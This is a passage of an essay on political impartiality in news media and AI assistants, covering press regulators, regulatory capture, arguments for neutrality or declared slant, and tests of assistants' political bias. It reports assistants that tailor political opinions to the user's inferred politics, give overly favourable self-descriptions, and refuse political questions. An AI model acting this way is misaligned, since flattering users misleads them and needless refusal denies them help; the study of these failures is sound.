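In March 2016, three months before the referendum on leaving the European Union, the *Sun* ran the front-page headline "Queen backs Brexit". Buckingham Palace complained, and ten weeks later IPSO ruled that the headline was significantly misleading because the article did not support it. IPSO required the *Sun* to print the ruling, which it did more than a month before the vote. By contrast, Ofcom took 14 weeks to rule on GB News's programme with Sunak, and the channel delayed the on-air statement by going to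 court. But the *Sun*'s editor did not accept that the paper had made a mistake, and IPSO had no power over its campaign to leave the EU.

IPSO can fine a publisher up to £1 million for serious and systemic failings, but it fined nobody in its first ten years. In 2022 a *Sun* column by Jeremy Clarkson about the Duchess of Sussex drew more than 25,000 complaints. IPSO ruled that the column was sexist and required the paper to publish the finding, but did not fine it.

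American newspapers correct their errors voluntarily. The journalism scholar Scott Maier asked sources for stories in ten daily papers to check those stories. In 2007 he reported that the papers had corrected fewer than 2% of the stories in which the sources found factual errors. Sources often don't tell the newspaper about a mistake, so the figure reflects unreported errors as well as editors' reluctance to publish corrections.

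Lawsuits can cost media companies much more. In 2023 Fox News paid $787.5 million to settle a defamation suit by Dominion, a maker of voting machines, over false claims that its machines had rigged the 2020 election. But suing is slow and risky. Tobitt (2026), in *Dale Vince wins damages on appeal over 'unfair' Daily Mail headline juxtaposition*, describes how Vince, a businessman, fought the *Daily Mail* for three years after it printed his picture beside a headline about another man, a "sex pest" donor. He won in July 2026. The next month a judge ordered Prince Harry and others, who had lost a privacy case against the same publisher, to pay higher than usual legal costs, as Tobitt (2026) reports in *Second 'overwhelming victory' for Mail publisher in Harry privacy case with costs*. Defamation law also protects only people and organizations that a story identifies, so it offers no remedy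 for a one-sided account of a tax.

Readers can punish a newspaper by no longer buying it. In April 1989, a crush at the Hillsborough football stadium fatally injured 97 Liverpool supporters. The *Sun* falsely reported that Liverpool fans had robbed the dead and attacked rescuers. By one widely quoted estimate, its daily sales around Liverpool fell from about 55,000 to 12,000. Many people there knew witnesses and could tell the story was false, but readers elsewhere couldn't, and the paper did not print a full front-page apology until 2012. Gentzkow and Shapiro's model would predict a stronger reaction where readers could check the story.

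Audiences sometimes punish accurate reporting. On election night in 2020, Fox News correctly projected that Joe Biden had won Arizona, and some angry viewers switched to Newsmax, a smaller conservative channel. Messages that Dominion obtained in its lawsuit against Fox show executives and presenters worrying about this loss while the channel gave airtime to claims of election fraud. The fear of losing viewers helped lead Fox to air the broadcasts for which it later paid Dominion.

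### Who exposes a scandal

Gentzkow, Glaeser and Goldin compared newspaper coverage of two scandals, one from the time of the party press and one from after its decline. The first involved Crédit Mobilier, a construction company that had made huge profits building a federally subsidized railway. A congressman had sold its shares cheaply to colleagues. The *New York Sun*, which opposed President Grant's re-election, printed the charges in September 1872, two months before the vote. Republican papers tended to ignore the story or dismiss it as a campaign lie, but the House investigated that winter and censured two members, one from each party.

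In the Teapot Dome scandal of the 1920s, Interior Secretary Albert Fall leased naval oil reserves to businessmen who gave him money. By then, newspapers on both sides reported the main facts, although their commentary differed. This suggests that a less partisan press informed people who would once have read only their own party's denial, but two cases are too few to establish that. Senate hearings on Teapot Dome also produced sworn testimony, which was harder to dismiss than a hostile newspaper's charges just before an election. And a paper that opposed Grant's reelection broke the Crédit Mobilier story.

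Newspapers' party preferences influence which scandals they cover. Riccardo Puglisi and James Snyder (2011) counted articles about 35 political scandals in about 200 American newspapers. Papers that usually endorsed Democrats gave relatively more coverage to Republican scandals, and papers that usually endorsed Republicans did the opposite. The difference remained after the researchers accounted for readers' politics. Most of these papers promised impartial news pages, but only editors enforced that promise, and it did not stop the editorial page's politics from influencing the news.

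Opposed papers can still expose more together than either would alone. Suppose each party has ten scandals in a year, and each paper reports nine of the other side's and three of its own side's. A reader of one paper learns of 12 of the 20 scandals, while a reader of both learns of at least 18.

Several competing papers are also harder to silence. The economists Timothy Besley and Andrea Prat (2006) modelled a government that pays news outlets to suppress a damaging story. Suppose the story is worth $1 million to a paper that prints it alone. The government has to offer every paper that much, because any one of them could print the story while the others stayed silent. Silencing two papers costs $2 million and silencing five costs $5 million, so a government willing to pay $3 million can suppress the story only in the two-paper market. A paper that wants the government to fall would demand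 even more.

Most of this argument also applies to impartial outlets. In 2011 the BBC's *Newsnight* dropped an investigation into sexual abuse by Jimmy Savile, a famous BBC presenter who had just died. ITV, which has the same duty of impartiality, exposed him the following year. ITV could do this without being partisan because it had its own editors and no reason to protect the BBC.

Opposition between papers fails as a check when they have the same thing to hide. Journalists at both the *News of the World*, a Murdoch tabloid, and the Labour-supporting Mirror papers illegally listened to people's voicemail. The *Guardian* reported in 2009 that the practice was widespread at the *News of the World*, but most other national papers gave the story little attention for the next two years. Opposition also fails when people read only one side, as Republican readers did in 1872, or when a town has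 papers from only one party.

Party loyalty has limits, however. The *Daily Telegraph* bought leaked records of MPs' expenses in 2009 and exposed Labour ministers first, but it began exposing Conservatives within days. The story sold a great many newspapers, so sparing the Conservatives would probably have cost the paper sales.

### Capture of the referee

Under an impartiality mandate, somebody has to decide what is impartial, and a government can take control of whoever decides. Poland's broadcasting law requires public television to be impartial. Soon after the conservative Law and Justice party won power in 2015, it passed a law that let a minister appoint and dismiss the managers of TVP, the public broadcaster. Although TVP was still legally required to be impartial, international observers concluded that it served as a campaign tool for the incumbent in the 2020 presidential election.

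Donald Tusk's coalition took office in December 2023, dismissed TVP's managers within a week and took its news channel off the air. President Andrzej Duda, an ally of Law and Justice, could have vetoed a new media law, so the culture minister used the state's powers as TVP's owner. When Duda vetoed TVP's funding, the minister put it into liquidation. The Helsinki Foundation for Human Rights, which had been critical of the old TVP, questioned whether this was legal. Law and Justice has since accused the broadcaster of favouring Tusk. After one government has captured a public broadcaster, the next may find it hard to restore impartiality without using similar methods.

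After Viktor Orbán returned to power in Hungary in 2010, the ruling party's majority in parliament chose every member of the council that supervised broadcasting. In a 2019 recording that Radio Free Europe later published, an editor told public media staff that their institution did not support the opposition and that anyone who objected could resign. Before the 2022 election, the opposition's candidate for prime minister got five minutes on public television.

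American broadcasters no longer have to follow the fairness doctrine, but they still need the Federal Communications Commission to approve their licences and mergers. In January 2025 its new chairman, Brendan Carr, revived complaints against ABC, CBS and NBC stations that his predecessor had dismissed, but not the one against a Fox station. The CBS complaint concerned the editing of an interview with Kamala Harris. CBS's parent company, Paramount, was waiting for the commission to approve a merger. In July Paramount paid $16 million to settle Trump's own lawsuit over the interview. About three weeks later the commission approved the merger, after the buyer promised to appoint an ombudsman to review complaints of bias. Paramount said the settlement and the merger were unrelated.

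That September, Carr suggested that stations could face action over remarks by the ABC comedian Jimmy Kimmel about the killing of Charlie Kirk, a conservative activist. ABC suspended Kimmel's show within hours and brought it back less than a week later. In January 2026 the commission warned that television talk shows might not qualify for the news exemption from the equal-time rule for rival candidates. The next month Stephen Colbert, a CBS host, released an interview with a Democratic Senate candidate online instead of on air. CBS's lawyers had warned that broadcasting it could require the network to offer time to the candidate's opponents.

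Democrats have used broadcasting rules in a similar way. In the 1960s, party officials helped organize fairness complaints against right-wing radio stations. One of them, Bill Ruder, later said the aim was to harass the stations until right-wing programmes became too expensive to carry.

Britain has stronger protections, but ministers choose the BBC's chair. Richard Sharp resigned from that job in 2023 because he had not fully disclosed his role in arranging a loan guarantee for Boris Johnson, the prime minister who had selected him. In *The political meddling that led to BBC crisis*, Barnett (2025) argues that poor editorial judgement and interference by the BBC's political critics both contributed to the resignations of Davie and Turness. That is plausible, because critics with a political motive can still be right that an edit was misleading.

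### The owner's interest

A newspaper's owner can suppress stories much as a captured regulator can. In 1922 the *Denver Post*, which called itself independent, attacked the Teapot Dome leases. Its co-owner Frederick Bonfils then made a deal worth up to $1 million with Harry Sinclair, the oilman who held the main lease, and the attacks stopped. A party label would not have warned readers about this, because they may know that a paper is conservative without knowing which contracts its owner hopes to win.

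Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon and owner of the *Washington Post*, stopped the paper from endorsing Kamala Harris in October 2024. He said that endorsements make newspapers seem biased, but critics suspected that he wanted to protect his companies' government contracts. About 250,000 subscribers cancelled. They could respond because the decision became public, but readers usually don't find out when an owner quietly drops a story.

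One owner's interests are less dangerous when other papers have different owners, since a rival can print what the first suppresses. A captured regulator can pressure every licensed channel at once. But a government can also bring private outlets under common control. In November 2018 the owners of more than 400 Hungarian media outlets, many of them businessmen close to Orbán, gave them to a single pro-government foundation. The government exempted the transfer from competition review.

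## The moral arguments for reticence and for openness

Findings about trust, polarization and accountability aren't enough to determine how an assistant ought to behave. Someone might think that a company serving the whole public owes its users impartiality even if a partisan assistant would do no measurable harm, or that it owes them the truth about its assistant's slant even if knowing it would make them trust the assistant less.

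### Equal respect for people who disagree

People who reason carefully and in good faith still disagree about morality, religion and politics, yet the same laws bind them all. If citizens are equals, nobody should impose a law on others for reasons they could not reasonably accept. A source that advises everyone about the laws should therefore not favour one camp's idea of what is right.

In *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited* (1997), the American philosopher John Rawls calls reasoning that meets this standard *public reason*. For example, a legislator who wants to abolish the death penalty should be able to defend the change by appealing to something like fair trials, not only by quoting scripture.

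Rawls's premises don't lead to an impartial assistant, however. He applies public reason to judges, officials and candidates for office, and writes that it does not apply to "media of any kind". For citizens, following it is a moral duty, since a legal duty would conflict with freedom of speech. Public reason restricts the reasons people give, not the conclusions they reach. A judge who follows it still has to decide the case. An assistant could meet Rawls's standard and still take a side, for example by arguing that the death penalty should be abolished because courts sometimes convict innocent people.

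Coercion is the usual reason to demand public justification, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Justification*, and an assistant's answer doesn't force anyone to do anything. The argument is stronger when a government department uses an assistant to explain the law or help decide claims, because the assistant then speaks for an institution that can coerce.

Another basis for public reason suits ordinary assistants better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Reason* describes a less developed view in which citizens who justify laws to one another in shared terms have a valuable relationship, a kind of civic friendship. If supporters and opponents of the death penalty all consult the same assistant, each group has reason to resent learning that it serves the other side. Stray's *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (2025) similarly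 treats fairness to each side as the democratic default. This reasoning applies to an assistant offered to everyone but not to one that openly serves conservatives, just as nobody expects a trade union's magazine to speak for employers.

An assistant can respect users and still change their opinions. Stray points out that a developer could train a model to have no effect on how people intend to vote, but that such a model would keep people from changing their minds even when they had good evidence for doing so. It might hide important facts or lie to achieve this. An impartial assistant can therefore persuade people, as long as it does so by giving them a fair account of the arguments.

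### One adviser for millions

Suppose 1,000 newspaper columnists each have a political lean, independent of the others, that typically moves their readers' opinions 2 points to the left or right. Most of these leans cancel out, so the average shift in opinion is typically about 2 / √1000, or 0.06 points. If all the readers switch to one assistant with a lean of the same size, no other leans offset it and the average shift is 2 points.

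The argument from power adds two premises to this arithmetic. The first is that assistants can change political opinions. Stray describes a 2024 experiment by Yujin Potter and colleagues in which conversations with several models made people up to two percentage points more likely to say they would vote for Joe Biden. The researchers had asked the models to share their own thoughts but not to persuade anyone. The second premise is that the public can't remove a developer who misuses this influence. If both are true, developers should not use their assistants to favour a side.

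The argument depends on market concentration, so it gives little reason for a conservative assistant with 1% of the market to be impartial. It also supports breaking up the market as much as it supports an impartiality mandate. An impartial assistant would still be powerful. AI as Normal Technology's *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?* separates the risk that chatbots nudge users towards a worldview from the risk that they narrow the range of opinions people consider acceptable. An assistant that gives everyone the same two respectable positions on the death penalty avoids the first risk but not the second. A law that imposed one definition of impartiality on every assistant would give whoever wrote the definition the power to narrow the range of acceptable opinions.

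### The civil servant, the teacher and the doctor

British civil servants must serve ministers of any party equally well. English law forbids schools to promote partisan political views, and the General Medical Council tells doctors not to express political beliefs in ways that exploit patients' vulnerability or are likely to distress them. An AI assistant also helps people of every political persuasion with their work, homework and health, so perhaps it should show the same restraint.

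These professions have different reasons for reticence. A civil servant may have to serve a different party after the next election. Pupils have to attend school and may hesitate to contradict the person who marks their essays. Patients are often ill and have usually come about something other than politics. Most assistant users, by contrast, are adults who can end the conversation, and some have asked a political question directly. The civil servant's reason applies best to assistants, because the same assistant serves supporters of every party, and the teacher's reason applies when the user is a child.

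Reticence protects the public only if the private opinion stays out of the work, and even doctors don't always keep it out. Eitan Hersh and Matthew Goldenberg found in 2016 that Republican and Democratic doctors in the United States would treat the same hypothetical patients differently on politicized subjects such as abortion and guns. The problem is worse for an assistant because explaining is its work, and it could slant its explanations while declining every request for its opinion.

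Assistants should also be equally reticent with every user. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) ran 7,500 scripted conversations with six assistants. The simulated users revealed randomly assigned political views and then asked a question such as whether abortion should be legal. Timoneda counted an answer as a refusal if the assistant gave no view of its own, even if it described both sides.

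Google's Gemma always refused to take a position on abortion. Claude took one in 35% of its answers to strongly conservative users, but in 5% or fewer for any other group. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 nearly always took a position, but on a scale from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases), its answers averaged 8.4 for strongly liberal users and 4.8 for strongly conservative ones. A civil servant who shared opinions mainly with callers from one party, or changed them to suit the caller, would be breaking the impartiality rule. Users can't easily catch an assistant doing this, because each sees only the answers it gives them.

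### Is it dishonest to appear neutral?

*Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) reports that ChatGPT describes itself as having no political preferences when asked directly, and cites several studies that found a left-wing lean in its answers. People who believe they are getting neutral information will be less careful with it. If the information is slanted, the assistant has misled them, and misleading people is wrong. Many critics conclude that assistants should declare their politics.

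This is a good argument against false claims of neutrality, but a declared viewpoint is only one way to stop making them. A developer could also reduce the slant, or say that it aims for impartiality and publish the tests that its assistant fails. "I have no political opinions" might be literally true of software whose answers lean left, so a developer should make claims about the answers instead. A company that has seen evidence of a slant and still advertises neutrality is deceiving its users, though one that wrongly believes its assistant is neutral hasn't lied.

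Keeping quiet can also be a failure of candour. Thompson, in *Public Reason and Precluded Reasons*, observes that public reason can look more like a vice than a virtue, because it means leaving out reasons that bear on a decision. How strongly this complaint applies to an assistant depends on what the assistant leaves out. If the evidence on a factual question favours one side, users lose something important when the assistant doesn't tell them. They lose much less by not learning whether it "thinks" murderers deserve to die, since that is evidence only about the assistant.

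### Choosing an adviser

Adults choose their own newspapers, clergy and financial advisers, and choosing whom to listen to is part of running one's own life. On this view, adults should be free to choose a partisan assistant, and it should declare its viewpoint so that they know what they are choosing. *Free to Speak, Not to Listen* (Blog of the APA, 2026) imagines a government that bans the sale of politically biased chatbots. Such a ban would limit what all citizens could hear without stopping any of them from speaking, and the article asks whether people can lose free speech in this way.

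Respect for users' autonomy is a strong reason not to outlaw partisan assistants, but a much weaker reason to make a general-purpose assistant partisan, because someone who opens it to ask about a recipe has not chosen a political adviser. Autonomy can also favour impartiality, which leaves the decision to the user. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) include autonomy among the moral reasons for neutrality in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*.

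It is unclear whether people would choose chatbots that share their politics or neutral ones. Free Systems' *Don't Let AI Choose Your Politics For You* cites research in which users preferred chatbots that shared their politics, even though those chatbots left them less informed. But in a study its author ran with Westwood and Grimmer, Democrats and Republicans both liked neutral answers best. People may enjoy agreement during a conversation but prefer balance when they judge the answers.

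### Hearing a view from a believer

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that people can't judge an opposing view fairly if they hear the arguments for it only from their own teachers. He thought they need to hear those arguments "from persons who actually believe them", because believers will make the strongest case. A balanced summary by someone who holds neither view could leave out what makes each one convincing.

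Mill wanted people to hear arguments from those who believe them, and an openly conservative assistant doesn't clearly meet that condition. The same model can argue for the death penalty in one conversation and against it in the next, and a system prompt that makes it always argue for one side doesn't give it convictions. Mill's reason for wanting believers, that they try hardest to defend their view, still matters because any assistant can make a feeble case. He also wanted people to hear both sides argued in earnest, which a conservative who consults only a conservative assistant will not do.

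Impartial broadcasters handle this by inviting supporters and opponents to speak for themselves. An assistant can similarly quote and link to people who hold each view. On the death penalty, these people might include a victim's brother who wants an execution and a former prisoner who was wrongly sentenced to death.

### Is neutrality impossible?

If neutrality is impossible, nobody can keep a promise to be neutral. Fisher and colleagues give several arguments that it is impossible, some much better than others.

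Fisher and colleagues point out that neutrality already favours values such as tolerance and civility. That is true, but most people on both sides of the death penalty debate accept those values, so an assistant can rely on them without favouring either side. They concede that some forms of neutrality based on such values may be possible. They also argue that the political spectrum has no neutral point, because moderates have a position too. This is a good objection to an assistant that always recommends a compromise, but not to one that explains each side's case without recommending anything.

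A third argument is that inaction helps the stronger side, as when a country stays out of a war between unequal armies. An assistant that refuses to discuss a law does slightly help those who want to keep it, but one that explains the case for repeal is not inactive in that way.

The technical argument is more persuasive. Models pick up slants in training, and their answers vary at random, so even a model that is neutral on average will sometimes produce a biased answer. Developers can't currently remove all of this bias, but they can remove some, and Fisher and colleagues quote the philosopher Joseph Raz's remark that neutrality "can be a matter of degree". An answer with two paragraphs on wrongful convictions and two on victims' families may not be perfectly neutral, but it is more neutral than one with four paragraphs on one and a single line on the other.

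Wall explains in *The legacy of Joseph Raz* that Raz thought the state should actively promote people's good, so he was not recommending neutrality. Raz's remark shows that a source can approach neutrality, but leaves open whether it should.

Fisher and colleagues propose eight ways to approximate neutrality. Some apply to a single answer (the output), some to an assistant's behaviour as a whole (the system), and one to all the assistants that people use (the ecosystem).

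| Level | Approximation | How it works | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | Refusal | The assistant declines to answer | Users get no help, and refusing only one side's questions creates a slant |
| Output | Avoidance | It gives related facts but no direct answer | Users may be confused, and a bare fact can look like an endorsement |
| Output | Reasonable pluralism | It presents every reasonable view | Answers get long, somebody must define "reasonable", and weak claims may look strong |
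| Output | Output transparency | It labels a biased answer as biased | The answer can still influence users |
| System | Uniform neutrality | It treats all users and both sides alike | It can't tailor answers, and they may all share a slant |
| System | Reflective neutrality | It mirrors each user's own politics | It reinforces what users already believe |
| System | System transparency | The developer publishes the assistant's biases | The biases remain |
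| Ecosystem | Neutrality through diversity | Many assistants have different slants | Users face conflicting answers and need to know each slant |

The list covers more than neutrality in the usual sense. The two kinds of transparency are forms of disclosure, and neutrality through diversity is external pluralism. Uniform and reflective neutrality contradict each other. Fisher and colleagues write uniform neutrality as M(x|K) ≈ M(x|L), meaning that the system M should answer question x in about the same way whether its information about the user is K or L. Reflective neutrality breaks that rule by design. It resembles GPT-5.5's answers on abortion and hardly seems neutral, because a liberal and a conservative would get differently slanted answers.

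Their formula for diversity is also too weak. It requires the variance of different systems' answers to exceed some threshold, but variance measures only how far apart the answers are. Three assistants at −1, −5 and −9 on a scale from −10 (far left) to 10 (far right) would have a high variance even though all three are on the left.

### Can an assistant declare its own lean?

Declaring an assistant's slant accurately requires somebody to know what it is, and asking the assistant is a poor way to find out. So even if perfect neutrality is impossible, it does not necessarily follow that every assistant should declare its slant.

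Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked 12 models to predict their own behaviour in nine tests, such as how often they would abandon a correct answer under pressure. The predictions barely correlated with what the models did (0.04). The correlation rose to 0.24 when the models were shown the exact test questions, but they did about as well (0.28) when asked about capable AI agents in general. Their self-descriptions were also too favourable. None of the tests measured political slant, though there is no obvious reason to expect better self-knowledge there.

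Other evidence is less discouraging, but it is still not a sound basis for a label. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models have a limited ability to detect their internal states, though they may have made up some of the details they gave. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the overall evidence mixed.

Outside testers can measure a model's slant without the model's help, but they may find that it changes with who is asking. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave six models 500 survey questions that divide Democrats from Republicans. When the models had no information about who was asking, their answers were closer to Democrats' on 70% to 77% of the questions. When the person asking claimed to be a conservative Republican, that share fell to between 14% and 43%.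 The label "leans left" would fit the first set of answers but would be misleading for most of the second.

A model's slant can also change with a new release. Timoneda found that Grok 3 adapted its abortion answers to both liberals and conservatives, while Grok 4.3 did so only for conservatives. A developer would have to repeat the tests and revise the label with each version. Fisher and colleagues suggest a "political nutrition label" that would report bias separately for different issues and countries. This would be more accurate than a one-word label, but harder to take in.

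The impossibility argument therefore counts against perfect declarations as much as against perfect neutrality. Both require the same measurements, and both can be approximated. Declaration is easier when a developer deliberately builds a partisan assistant, because the developer knows which viewpoint it intended. Even then, the assistant's views may not match the intention, as Truth Search's left-leaning quiz answers suggest.

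### Where values end and facts begin

Both arrangements need a boundary between disputes over values and settled facts. An impartial assistant needs it to avoid false balance. An openly conservative assistant may argue that executions are just, but its declared viewpoint does not excuse denying that courts have sentenced innocent people to death.

A single question often involves both facts and values, as the death penalty does. American courts have sentenced innocent people to death, which is a matter of fact. Whether executions deter murder is also a factual question, but it is unresolved. A committee of the US National Research Council concluded in 2012 that the existing studies could not answer it. Whether a murderer deserves to die is a question of values. An assistant should state that innocent people have been sentenced to death, explain the uncertainty about deterrence and set out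 the arguments about whether murderers deserve to die.

Researchers who test assistants also have to draw this boundary, and their choices are disputable. Timoneda treated abortion as contested but climate change as settled, and gave the top score to answers saying that warming is both caused by humans and serious. The human cause is a scientific finding, but how serious warming is depends on both science and how much people care about future generations or distant countries. Most of Grok's answers to climate sceptics accepted the human cause but played down the severity, so their low scores reflect factual error and possibly a difference in values. Between a fifth and a third of the answers called the warming mostly natural, which is a factual error regardless of values.

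Human rights raise the same difficulty. Fisher and colleagues turned articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights into questions and decided that assistants should answer them directly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, instead gave several viewpoints 69% of the time. Giving several viewpoints on the ban on slavery would be absurd, but the declaration also includes a right to medical care, and Americans disagree about whether the government should guarantee it.

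Some people think that good values and accurate facts naturally produce a left-wing lean. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) argues that training a model to be harmless and honest will push it to the left, because those aims fit progressive principles. But conservatives also want to prevent harm, and opponents of abortion consider abortion a harm. The argument works only if the developer has already adopted a progressive view of what counts as harm.

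If one party's politicians make more false claims about a subject, an assistant that corrects every false claim will correct that party more often. Applying the same standard to both parties therefore produces unequal numbers of corrections. To keep the numbers equal, the assistant would have to overlook some errors or invent others. But a developer with a slanted idea of the facts would defend its assistant's unequal corrections in the same way.

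Following public opinion would not settle which questions an assistant should treat as open. In 1986 the media scholar Daniel Hallin observed that journalists try to be balanced only within a "sphere of legitimate controversy". Outside it, they treat some views as common sense and others as unworthy of a hearing. American reporting on the Vietnam War changed as the consensus among politicians broke down. An assistant that treated a question as open whenever the public was divided would have given defenders of slavery an equal hearing in 1850.

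## Defining and measuring an assistant's impartiality

Ofcom judges impartiality one programme at a time, which works because everyone who watches a programme sees the same thing. An assistant gives millions of people different answers in private. Anyone enforcing an impartiality mandate would have to test a sample of those answers, using a standard that different judges would apply in much the same way.

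AI companies have written standards for their own assistants. Academic researchers have proposed relying on the public instead, either by asking readers whether an answer is slanted or by asking people on opposing sides whether they approve of it.

### Standards that companies write and grade

To check whether ChatGPT is as objective as the Model Spec requires, OpenAI divides political bias into five types, which it calls axes.

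| Axis | What counts as bias | Example on the death penalty |
|---|---|---|
| User invalidation | Dismissing the user's view in political terms, beyond correcting facts | Putting the user's phrase "justice for victims" in scare quotes |
| User escalation | Amplifying the slant of the question | Answering an angry question about executions with angrier language |
| Personal political expression | Giving an opinion as the assistant's own | "I think executions are wrong" |
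| Asymmetric coverage | Emphasizing one side when the user hasn't asked for that | Four paragraphs on wrongful convictions and one line on victims' families |
| Political refusal | Declining a political question without a valid reason | Refusing to explain the case for executions |

GPT-5 thinking grades each answer from 0 to 1, where 0 means no bias. It was also one of the models tested, so it graded its own answers. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than earlier ones, the worst of which scored 0.138. These scores are hard to judge because even the sample answers OpenAI prepared to illustrate its standard did not score zero. The test leaves out web search, so it would miss any slant from the choice of outlets.

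OpenAI also estimates that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT replies show any sign of political bias. The figure is low partly because most replies have nothing to do with politics. If political replies made up 0.5% of the total, roughly their share of American conversations with Claude, 0.01% of all replies would be 2% of the political ones.

Claude's constitution, Anthropic's equivalent of the Model Spec, compares Claude's role to that of a judge, a mediator or a civil servant. Under the constitution, Claude should give balanced information on contested questions and generally not volunteer its opinions on them, but it should speak plainly where the evidence is clear. It should also be able to put each side's case in terms that people on that side would accept.

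Anthropic tests for even-handedness with pairs of opposing requests, such as one for an essay supporting the death penalty and another for an essay opposing it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, describes 1,350 pairs on 150 topics. A Claude model grades the answers, checking whether the two in each pair are comparable in depth and quality, whether they acknowledge other views, and whether Claude refused either request.

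Without a system prompt, Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3% for even-handedness, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5, and refused 2.1% of requests, down from 5.1%. Most of the improvement came from requests for persuasion and for funny stories with a political message. On Claude's public website, where the system prompt includes an instruction to be even-handed, Fable 5.1 did about as well as other recent Claude models.

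The two companies' tests could give different results for the same assistant. An assistant that enthusiastically agreed with every user would write equally good essays for both sides and could score well on Anthropic's main measure, but it would lose points for escalation on OpenAI's test. Anthropic's paired prompts also can't directly test a neutral question such as "Should the death penalty be kept?", because the question has no opposite to pair it with.

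In *AI's Political Architecture*, the political economist Andrew Hall objects to companies grading themselves. A model used as a grader may fail to detect a slant it shares, and Hall's research with Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer found that models' grades often differ from the public's. Hall adds that people are unlikely to trust the results anyway.

Using another company's model as the grader helps a little. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes a check on 250 prompts with OpenAI's GPT-5 as a second grader. The two graders' results differed most for Meta's Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair of answers when one of them sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. The graders applied different standards of even-handedness, which suggests that the written definition was too vague.

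### Asking readers whether an answer is slanted

In a 2025 study, Westwood, Grimmer and Hall used public ratings to measure the political slant of 24 models. The models answered questions on 30 political topics, and 10,007 Americans compared the answers in pairs and said which way they leaned. A model's score is the average of these ratings. According to the abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *New data on the political slant of AI models* (2025), people saw nearly all the models as leaning significantly to the left, and saw one widely used model as leaning left on 24 of the 30 topics. Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that on 18 of the 30 questions, people thought nearly every model's answer leaned left.

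*AI's Political Architecture* compares how Republicans and Democrats perceived the slant of five leading models. Republicans saw more left-wing slant, as research on the hostile media effect would predict, but Democrats also saw a left-wing slant in three of the five. The Democrats' perceptions are better evidence of a real slant than the Republicans', because people usually see less slant in answers that favour their own side.

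Supporters of both parties and independents gave the highest quality ratings to the answers they considered unslanted. But the same people judged both slant and quality, so some may have called an answer neutral because they liked it.

A separate part of the study avoids that problem by changing the answers. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports that a simple instruction to be neutral reduced the left-wing slant people perceived and made them more satisfied. Republicans also became modestly more interested in using the models again.

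Perceived slant has several weaknesses as a legal standard. Opposite complaints can cancel out in the average. If Republicans rate an answer one point to the left and Democrats rate it one point to the right, the average is zero, the same as if everyone had found it fair. People can also see a slant in accurate facts, as the researchers warn. And an assistant could get a perfect score by refusing to answer, since a refusal may favour neither side.

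### Maximum equal approval

Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, ask people on each side of an issue how much they approve of an answer. Under their proposed definition, which refusals would fail, a neutral answer gets as much approval as possible while keeping the two sides' approval equal.

Let s₁(x, y) be one side's average approval of answer y to question x, and s₂(x, y) the other side's. An answer is on the *Pareto frontier*, P(x), if no other possible answer would win more approval from one side without losing some from the other. The maximum equal approval answer, y\*, is the one on the frontier with the smallest gap:

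y\* = the y in P(x) that minimizes |s₁(x, y) − s₂(x, y)|

Suppose an assistant could give four answers to a question about the death penalty, with approval measured from 0 to 1.

| Answer | Supporters' approval | Opponents' approval | Gap | On the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argues for keeping it | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 | Yes |
| Explains both cases | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.02 | Yes |
| Argues for abolishing it | 0.45 | 0.78 | 0.33 | Yes |
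| Refuses to answer | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | No |

The refusal has no gap, but it is not on the frontier because each side prefers every other answer to it, even the one that argues against that side. Of the three answers on the frontier, the explanation of both cases has the smallest gap, so it is the neutral one.

If the frontier is continuous and includes answers that favour each side, it must cross the line of equal approval. It can cross only once, because both sides would prefer the higher of any two points on that line, so the lower one would not be on the frontier. In practice researchers can test only a few answers, and the rule for choosing among them can matter. Suppose the best two answers score (0.70, 0.62) and (0.60, 0.64). A rule that minimizes the gap would choose the second, although that lowers one side's score by 0.10 and raises the other's by only 0.02. A rule that maximizes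 the lower score would choose the first. Stray and colleagues tried both rules on their data and found little difference.

They borrow their reasoning partly from conflict mediation, where a mediator stays neutral to keep both sides' trust. They would rather have one source that everyone trusts than several that only their own supporters trust, which is a case for internal pluralism over external pluralism. They think the public needs some neutral assistants, but not that every assistant has to be neutral.

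### Testing the definition on 7,434 people

Stray and colleagues took ten questions on each of 20 contested American issues from Reddit posts. The questions ranged from neutral to strongly charged, and each got eight answers, for a total of 1,600. Five were default answers, one from each of five companies' models. GPT 5.4 wrote the other three, with one arguing for one side, one arguing for the other, and one giving each side a short paragraph. The 7,434 participants stated their own positions on four issues and read one answer on each, without knowing which model had written it.

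Raters scored their agreement with statements such as "I approve of this AI response" on a five-point scale from 0 (strongly disagree) to 1 (strongly agree). An average of 0.69 is a little short of "agree" and doesn't mean that 69% of people approved.

| Answer | Conservative side's approval | Liberal side's approval | Issues on which it had maximum equal approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 10% |
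| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 15% |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 15% |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0% |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0% |
| GPT, conservative | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0% |
| GPT, liberal | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0% |
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 60% |

The balanced answers did best. The two sides' approval differed by less than 5% on average, and each side's approval was less than 10% below its approval of answers that agreed with it. When people rated whether an answer was fair, the difference was 2% or less. On every issue, at least one kind of answer scored above 0.60 with both sides.

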